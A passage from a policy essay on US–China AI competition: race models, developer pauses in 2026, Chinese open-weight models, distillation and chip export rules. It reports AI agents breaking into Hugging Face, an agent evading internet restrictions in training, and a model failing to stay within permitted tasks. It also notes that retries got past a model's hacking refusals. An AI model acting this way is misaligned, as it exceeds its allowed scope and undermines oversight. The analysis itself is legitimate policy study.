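where C is the cost of losing control, measured against a benefit of 1 for winning safely, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state that will probably lose anyway has more to gain from racing, so it needs a greater fear of catastrophe to stop.

If the states are equal, q is 0.5 for both, and each will join a pause if C is above 1.6. With a capability gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88 percent of the time and will join a pause however small C is, but the follower will join only if C is above 3.6. If both states put C at 2.5, equal states could settle on either a joint pause or a race, while with the gap the leader pauses and the follower races.

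This is bad for an agreement but not necessarily for safety. Under the same formulas, the follower overtakes the paused leader about 38 percent of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 6 percent, compared with zero for a joint pause and 15 percent for a race between equals. Widening the gap therefore rules out both the best result and the worst. It reduces the risk if equal states would have had more than a 38 percent chance of racing, and increases it if they would have had less. So among people who accept the model, those who are more pessimistic about diplomacy with Beijing have a better case for denying China chips.

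The model has only two states, each of which chooses once, and it ends when one of them succeeds. A real follower could keep working after losing. It might also agree to a pause in exchange for chips, which the model does not include.

### Making defeat less costly

Making defeat less harmful can also encourage restraint, without removing any developer from the race. If the advantage of winning is 70 percent of what it was in the previous example, the follower's threshold falls from 3.6 to about 2.2. A follower that puts C at 2.5 would then join the pause, even though it is still behind.

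Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, propose that developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. A firm that pledges a share τ of the prize to causes with a "donation enmity" of d multiplies its effective enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Suppose every firm pledges half and considers the donations 40 percent as bad as a disaster (d = 0.4). An enmity of 0.8 then falls to 0.5, and with a gap of 0.2 the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.40. However, the winner might become powerful enough to ignore a court that tried to enforce the pledge. Governments would also find it harder to share a military advantage than companies would to share profits.

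Gan finds that publishing research could end the contest. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, publication takes time, companies keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### The cost of concentration

The argument for having fewer developers implies that a single developer would be best. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lone team has no competitors, so it would take every precaution. But if its owners or its government used an obedient system to seize power, no rival could restrain them, so a lower risk of losing control could come with a higher risk of misuse.

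Economists have other reasons to worry about concentration. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, warns that without suitable measures AI could produce inequality far beyond anything people have experienced, and considers competition policy critical to preventing it. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who think government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the profits of established companies. The number of developers that minimizes the risk of losing control of AI may therefore not minimize overall risk, though these concerns don't prove that more competitors would be safer.

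Concentration can also make the race more dangerous while it lasts. The more power the winner will have, the worse it is to lose, so enmity should rise. With a gap of 0.2, an increase in enmity from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety from 0.40 to 0.20. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* accepts part of this problem. It says people can agree that few actors should control powerful AI but disagree about which ones, and that Americans shouldn't expect Chinese researchers to support controls that favor America.

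An extra developer could even reduce the risk if it were careful enough. UChicago Harris reports that a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private companies to be more cautious. This depends on the companies believing that the project is cautious.

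## Whether a lead over rivals gets spent on safety

A developer that is far enough ahead could stop improving its models for a while once they became dangerous, learn to control them better, and still finish first. Armstrong and colleagues assume in their race model that the leader uses its whole lead for safety. Some supporters of chip denial expect the United States to do something similar, and the pauses of 2026 give a first indication of whether it would.

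### Amodei's argument

In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model at low cost, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that this made export controls on chips even more important. In an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he reasoned that if the United States and China were level, both would have strong economic and military reasons to keep going. Opponents of an American safety law could then say that China would jump ahead, and Amodei thought they would be right. But if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be 18 months ahead.

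A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected some of both to be necessary, but he favoured chip controls because speeding up leaves less time to be careful. He conceded that the plan might be futile.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, aims for an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It warns that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a rival's model) and support for American AI exports. None of these measures would slow an American developer. In the essay's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which is hard to reconcile with spending much of it on safety.

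By September, Amodei wanted his own industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators in every frontier company, getting developers in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could gain this time without losing its lead. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support.

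The argument depends on four premises:

- the developer in front is more careful than the ones behind it;
- its lead is long enough for the safety work it needs to do;
- it will spend the lead on that work instead of keeping it;
- competitors in its own country won't use up the lead first.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument. Denying China chips holds back Anthropic's competitors there, and a shared limit on the pace of AI development suits a company that is already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to list its shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The listing came on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that only rich, established companies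 could afford to comply with the rules he wants. This commercial interest is a good reason to check the argument's premises against what companies have done, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

### Whether the careful developer is in front

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". This is close to the opposite of MIRI's view. If he is right, it matters a great deal which developer leads.

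In late 2026 the leaders were Anthropic and OpenAI, which also topped the AI Safety Index, so by that measure the leaders were the more careful companies. But a national lead also protects less careful companies. Denying chips to China shields xAI from Chinese competition, even though two Chinese companies scored higher than xAI in the index.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it can make up for this by pulling competitors towards better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei says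 in a footnote that the tactic still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so it is only a partial reason to insist on being first.

### Whether the lead is long enough

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses an average lead of seven months and adds about two more for models that American companies have not yet released.

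If the lead is seven months and Chinese developers keep their present pace, six months of safety work with no other progress would leave the United States one month ahead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would leave it five to 17 months behind.

Chinese developers might slow down, however, because they learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the American advantage in computing power alone should give a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. The evidence for the second figure is weak. If it is roughly right and American companies held finished models back for an extra six months, their Chinese competitors would also have to wait six months longer to copy them, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would use up more of the lead, but probably not all of it. For instance,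 if half of Chinese progress depended on new American models, a year-long American halt would use up six months of the seven-month lead.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead in months matters less than the advantage in computing power. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American developer could then match its counterpart's research with about 29 percent of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers. He warns that the lead is illusory if another state can steal the model weights, which American companies are not on course to prevent. Time spent on security therefore uses up some of the lead but also protects it.

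The harder alignment is, the longer a lead has to be. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Even a 24-month lead would be too short, so he concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. By contrast, the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, described Amodei's plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

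Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI, since a country could be ahead in one ability and behind in another, or ahead in models and behind in factories and energy. The argument about safety depends on the lead in whichever abilities make a system dangerous, which an average score could misstate.

### What the developers held back in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare its latest models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models after an agent got around internet restrictions during training, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in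 internal tests, according to Reuters.

Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer. In November it announced that it had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said this was not a response to an incident. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* also describes an earlier delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

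The last column of the table compares each delay with a seven-month lead over China, or about 30 weeks.

| Developer | What it held back | Time | What prompted it | Share of 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About 17 weeks | Concern about hacking | 57% |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning before release | 2 weeks | Hugging Face break-in | 7% |
| OpenAI | Most other training and tool use by its best models | Open-ended when announced | Agent evaded internet restrictions | Unknown |
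| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Roughly 4 weeks, until GPT-6.2 | Failed internal tests | 13% |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks | Higher standard for security and alignment | At least 20% |

These percentages can't simply be added up, because the American lead is that of whichever American developer is in front. If OpenAI pauses and Anthropic carries on, the country may lose none of its lead. Most of the pauses were also partial. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during its delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Parrack adds that forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not have been slower overall.

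A company that gives up capability work during a pause loses more than time. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from training and running models, and was moving more than 100 others. Anthropic could also postpone the January start if its safeguards weren't ready.

Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. But Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches believes the delay was real. It also observes that new products kept arriving on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models came out ten days before the listing.

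### The nearest competitor is usually American

A company that pauses will probably lose customers to another American company before it loses them to a Chinese one. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because American developers "are rarely more than a few months apart". Such a delay would use up a fifth of a seven-month lead over China, but almost half of a three-month lead over OpenAI.

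Anthropic changed its own rules because of competition. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company dropped that promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A close American competitor could therefore be enough to prevent a pause, even if every Chinese company were years behind.

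Amodei's answer is regulation. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said an advantage of Western competitors was that one law could bind them all, whereas nothing similar binds the United States and China. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing of models above a set amount of compute, with a government power to block dangerous ones. By November he also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which is much shorter than the wait it thinks all developers should adopt.

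The longer wait would be a substantial use of the lead. A company that built two such models a year would wait four to six months a year, though it could continue other research in the meantime. Under a law like this, the lead over China would be the one that mattered, because no American company could gain by skipping the wait. Denying China chips would therefore do more for safety if the United States also regulated its own developers.

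Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

### Leads or accidents

Events in 2026 can be read as evidence that AI developers with a lead do use it to pause. Anthropic held Mythos back when it believed it was several months ahead, and it delayed pretraining while it was one of the two leaders. It did not attribute either decision to an accident. Its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors, so it expected to lose some of its lead.

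The other reading is that pauses follow accidents and last only as long as the nearest competitor allows. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped or failed tests. Amodei decided that the industry should slow down because of the growing use of AI to build its successors and the Hugging Face break-in, not because of a longer lead. Meta delayed a model while the company was behind the leaders, so a company doesn't need a lead to delay a release.

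The accidents explain OpenAI's behaviour better than the lead does, but the lead explains at least part of Anthropic's. Timing can't show which explanation is right, because the models became more dangerous in the same months that the accidents happened. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. A company that had always planned to slow down at the dangerous stage would therefore have started at about the same time as one frightened by the Hugging Face accident. But none of the reasons in the table is a longer lead over China, and the longest training pause of known length lasted about six weeks, far short of the six months in Amodei's original example.

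A longer lead over China might still help by making a slowdown politically easier. Alberto suggests that Amodei's proposal need not threaten Western dominance because China is too far behind. But Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump opposed slowing down because the United States was ahead and had to stay there, and that he said "whoever wins AI wins". On that reasoning, it is unclear how long the lead would have to be before the United States could slow down.

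## Chinese open-weight releases and the spread of frontier capability

A lead in AI keeps dangerous capabilities from criminals only until someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In late 2026, the first to do so would probably be a Chinese company, because most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models and the leading American ones don't.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

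A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, repair its safeguards or withdraw it, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. AISI didn't need to remove DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards, because when the model occasionally refused a hacking task, retrying a few times was enough.

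Publishing model weights also has benefits. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model it relies on. AISI's researchers need open weights for some of their safety work. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

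Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to use a certain model for an attack. If the model is closed, a careful company stops all but 20 of them and a careless company stops all but 300. If either company publishes the weights, all 1,000 can use the model, as long as they can rent the hardware. The careless company's weaker safeguards therefore let through 280 more attackers while the model is closed, but make no difference once the weights are public. The careful company's decision to publish adds 980. After release, misuse depends on who runs the model, and the developer affects it mainly by having decided to release it.

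A developer can also weaken a model before publishing it. Moonshot says it removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The published model solved 81 percent of the problems on a difficult hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the restriction, according to company figures reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This is a fairly small reduction, and someone with the weights and suitable data could try to reverse it. But it is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because the user has to teach the model something new.

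Publishing a model's weights also makes misalignment harder to correct. If Anthropic discovers that a closed model has a dangerous goal, it can turn the model off, but Moonshot can't turn off the copies of Kimi on other people's computers.

### The leading open-weight models

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights about two weeks later. The table compares the model with other open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability. The Qwen score comes from Tom's Hardware, which reports a score of 65 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

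| Open-weight model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | China | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | United States | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 30 |
| Qwen 3.8-27B | Alibaba | China | 20 |

China's advantage in open models depends heavily on one company, Moonshot. If Moonshot had kept its model closed, the best open-weight model in the table would score 33. If every Chinese developer had done the same, the best would be Inkling 2 Small at 31, two points lower. The drop without Moonshot might be smaller than the table suggests, because Artificial Analysis's *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* uses a different index and puts Tencent's Hy4 alongside Moonshot's Kimi at the top. Still, one company's decision to publish its model can matter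 more than which countries all the other developers are from.

### How far behind they are

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting how many months earlier a closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

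| Estimate | What the researchers tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
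| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed.

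The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one attempt with Opus.

The four-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show. Developers can prepare for a public test or accidentally train on its questions. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, partly because Chinese companies are finding chips harder to rent.

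In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then, however, the best closed model scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's index, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Because the 3.4-month lag measures how long GLM-5.2 took to reach a level that a closed model had already reached, it doesn't show how long GLM-5.2's successor will need to reach 60.

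### What four months buys

Suppose an American company releases a closed model in January that could help an amateur attack a power grid, and its safeguards stop everyone who tries. With a four-month lag, an open-weight model with the same ability appears in May, and people can remove its safeguards. The American company's safeguards have therefore protected the grid for four months. If the company had also delayed its release by three months after discovering the danger, and Chinese developers had needed the model's answers to make progress, defenders would have had seven months' warning.

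AISI calls this preparation time. How much it helps depends on how quickly people can improve their defences. If organisations fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every two months, 25 percent are still vulnerable after four months and 9 percent after seven. If they take six months to fix half, 63 percent are still vulnerable after four months and 45 percent after seven. A software company might manage the faster pace, but an electricity company with old equipment probably couldn't. Preparing for a new biological weapon could take years. We can't infer from any of the hacking tests how long open-weight models would take to become useful for making one.

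Fixing software can even help attackers. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 experiment with the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish their security fixes before users receive them in an update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws, and built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Even a defender who updates promptly would be exposed until the update arrives.

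Anthropic's Mythos Preview provides the closest thing to a real test of how far open models lag behind leading ones. In April 2026, AISI found that the model was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait of AISI said on 4 June that open models might be only five to seven months behind leading systems. According to the House committee, an American frontier developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks on software about as well as Mythos Preview. That was five months after AISI's finding, at the short end of Strait's range.

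The comparison covers one ability and comes from a competitor of Zhipu. Epoch AI still put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking overall. But Anthropic had held Mythos back until June, so if the September report is accurate, the ability was freely available about three months after Anthropic's customers could buy it.

The House committee also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The case is good evidence that criminals use open-weight models, but nobody has shown that the attacker would have failed with a closed one.

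If the four-month estimate is about right, a careful developer that keeps its model closed can delay the misuse of an ability but can't prevent it. The next developer's decision to publish then matters more than the first developer's safeguards. Each developer's decision about whether to publish also has less effect when several developers have similarly capable models. If Zhipu withholds a model and DeepSeek publishes an equally capable one a month later, Zhipu has delayed public access to that capability by one month.

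### Nationality or openness

Western companies other than Google and Mistral also publish weights. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron are other American examples, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Alibaba kept its Qwen4 model closed, as it had done with Qwen3-Max a year earlier.

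If Meta published the weights of a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, terrorists could misuse it just as easily, so openness is what matters here. The developer's nationality is a useful proxy for now because American companies mostly publish weaker models than they sell. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released two days later, scored 150.

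The hidden flaws the House committee warns of might be a separate reason to care about which country a model comes from. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the committee's treatment of specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that the food delivery company DoorDash already treats everything its models produce as untrusted. That precaution would limit the harm from a hidden flaw in any country's model, though a small business might not take it.

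A stronger reason is that different governments have authority over different developers. Congress could forbid Meta to publish a dangerous model, but it has no such power over Moonshot. American officials would therefore find it harder to stop a Chinese open release than an American one, even if the two were equally dangerous. Chinese officials would likewise find it harder to stop an open release by Nvidia than one by a Chinese developer.

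### Why Chinese developers publish their models

The House committee sees openness as a state strategy. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described using cheap exports to make foreigners dependent on Chinese technology. State investment funds and subsidised computing help the companies survive heavy losses. The committee compares this to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks. The House Select Committee on China, its partner in the investigation, made the same accusation in the headline *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

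Ordinary business reasons also explain much of the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send customer data to a server in Beijing, but they can run a downloaded model wherever they like. Airbnb says it uses Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. Price is another reason. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. In August, 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

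Moonshot releases the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre reports that businesses selling access to the model need a separate agreement with the company if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year. The House committee sees such terms as the start of a planned shift from offering cheap access to charging high prices once users are dependent. Moonshot could equally be a startup that wants a share of the profits others make from its model, and both explanations could be true.

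Chinese developers may not keep releasing their best models openly. In July 2026 Chinese officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The proposed limits covered both open and closed models. If Beijing adopted them, criminals elsewhere would lose access to the best new Chinese models, and the Chinese government would have more control over who used them. This would make misuse by outsiders less likely but would not change the likelihood of misuse by the state.

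*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The framework warns that flaws in a published model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals will find it easier to train "malicious models". The only remedy it proposes specifically for open models is better assessment of how flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it would not address criminal use of a model that has no flaws.

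The framework also recommends that developers leave sensitive information about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of the training data. This might help more because, as with Moonshot's removal of hacking data, the effect would last after the model is published. But the framework isn't binding, and a developer that followed this recommendation would also lose some useful science.

### Distillation

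American officials and companies say that Chinese developers have kept up partly by distillation. For example, a Chinese company might send Claude a million difficult programming questions and train its own model on the answers. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science office, accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". The House committee says federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect such answers. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic reported large-scale distillation attempts in October and stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Such edits had made it easier to extract Claude's reasoning.

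Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Most of the federal evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot fully confirm the accusation or the denial. Even if the copying happened as described, that would not show how much it contributed to the Chinese models' ability. The committee also found that American companies sell Chinese developers some of the data they train on, which is a similar but legal form of help.

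If distillation matters a great deal, the spread of dangerous abilities depends partly on American companies, because their closed models' answers help to train open ones. Better protection against distillation at Anthropic or OpenAI would then make Chinese models lag further behind, even if nothing changed in China. This protection might work best on the most dangerous subjects. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links that model's weakness at hacking to distillation. A plausible reason is that American companies block so many answers about hacking that competitors have little to copy.

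### Proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States

By late November 2026, the Trump administration had considered several ways to discourage Americans from using Chinese models but had not banned them. In 2025 the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government could sanction companies that steal through distillation. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. In November, Reuters reported that officials were discussing a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models.

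The House committee went further in its November report, recommending that Chinese models be banned from federal systems and federal contract work and removed from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh reports that a source at a Chinese developer told Nikkei Asia that lawmakers might even make it illegal to download the models.

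Chinese commentators see the reported US disclosure plan as protectionist. In Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, the industry analyst Xiang Ligang says the plan has more to do with domestic politics and competition than with the AI industry's needs. Nvidia also opposes restrictions on open-weight models, although Singh notes that it would profit from their wider use in the United States because businesses need chips to run them.

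These measures could protect American agencies from hidden flaws and from dependence on a supplier that Beijing controls, but they would do very little to prevent the misuse of published weights. Criminals in other countries can ignore an American ban, and a ban is unlikely to deter someone in the United States who already plans to attack a bank. The Entity List has the same weakness. Zhipu is already on it, and American cloud companies such as Modal still offer GLM-5.3.

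The House committee also wants the government to support American open-weight models with public computing power and lawful access to frontier models for training, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Uren thinks this is the committee's best idea, because American businesses will otherwise keep choosing the cheaper Chinese models. The programme would reduce American dependence on China, but if it produced an American model better than Kimi K3.1 Pro and published the weights, the lag between closed and open models would shrink, and anyone who wanted to misuse frontier AI could get it sooner.

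## How American chip controls select by nationality and what they have achieved

The US government can do little about a Chinese model once its weights are public, but it can make the chips for training the next one harder to get. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American chips in other countries. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, calls the rule the most significant expansion of computing controls so far under President Trump. Whether the rule applies to a company depends mainly on where the company has its headquarters, not on how carefully it builds its models.

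### From destinations to headquarters

The October 2022 controls depended on where the chips were sent, so Chinese companies could still use them through subsidiaries abroad. In November 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (Holland & Knight, 2026).

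The 2023 requirement covered chips "for an entity" with such a headquarters, but did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could no longer buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

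In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, and it also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removes most of it. The headquarters requirement remains in force. When exporters asked whether it had lapsed too, BIS told them in June 2026 that it still applied worldwide, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

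Meanwhile Washington had loosened its limits on direct sales. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS would now judge each application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. Its conditions included independent testing of the chips and a cap on sales to China at 50 percent of the volume sold to American customers. LexBlog reports that the government also introduced a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips that month.

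The H200 decision seems to have led to few lasting sales. Singh wrote in November that Nvidia had lost access to China's domestic chip market. The same month, Trump suggested that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### How the November rule works

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order changed the government's term, so the wording doesn't limit it to superhuman systems.

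An American company that wants to sell servers to a data centre in Tokyo needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China, Macau or another listed country. The seller has to obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

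If the data centre later rents that much computing power to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, and the owner or operator needs a licence for it. This applies even if the operator is Japanese and had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt from this part of the rule.

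Data centres that were already renting out this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS says it will consider applications case by case. By contrast, it still presumes it will refuse to let Chinese companies buy chips above the H200's class, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting the newest chips in Tokyo with a licence than of buying them.

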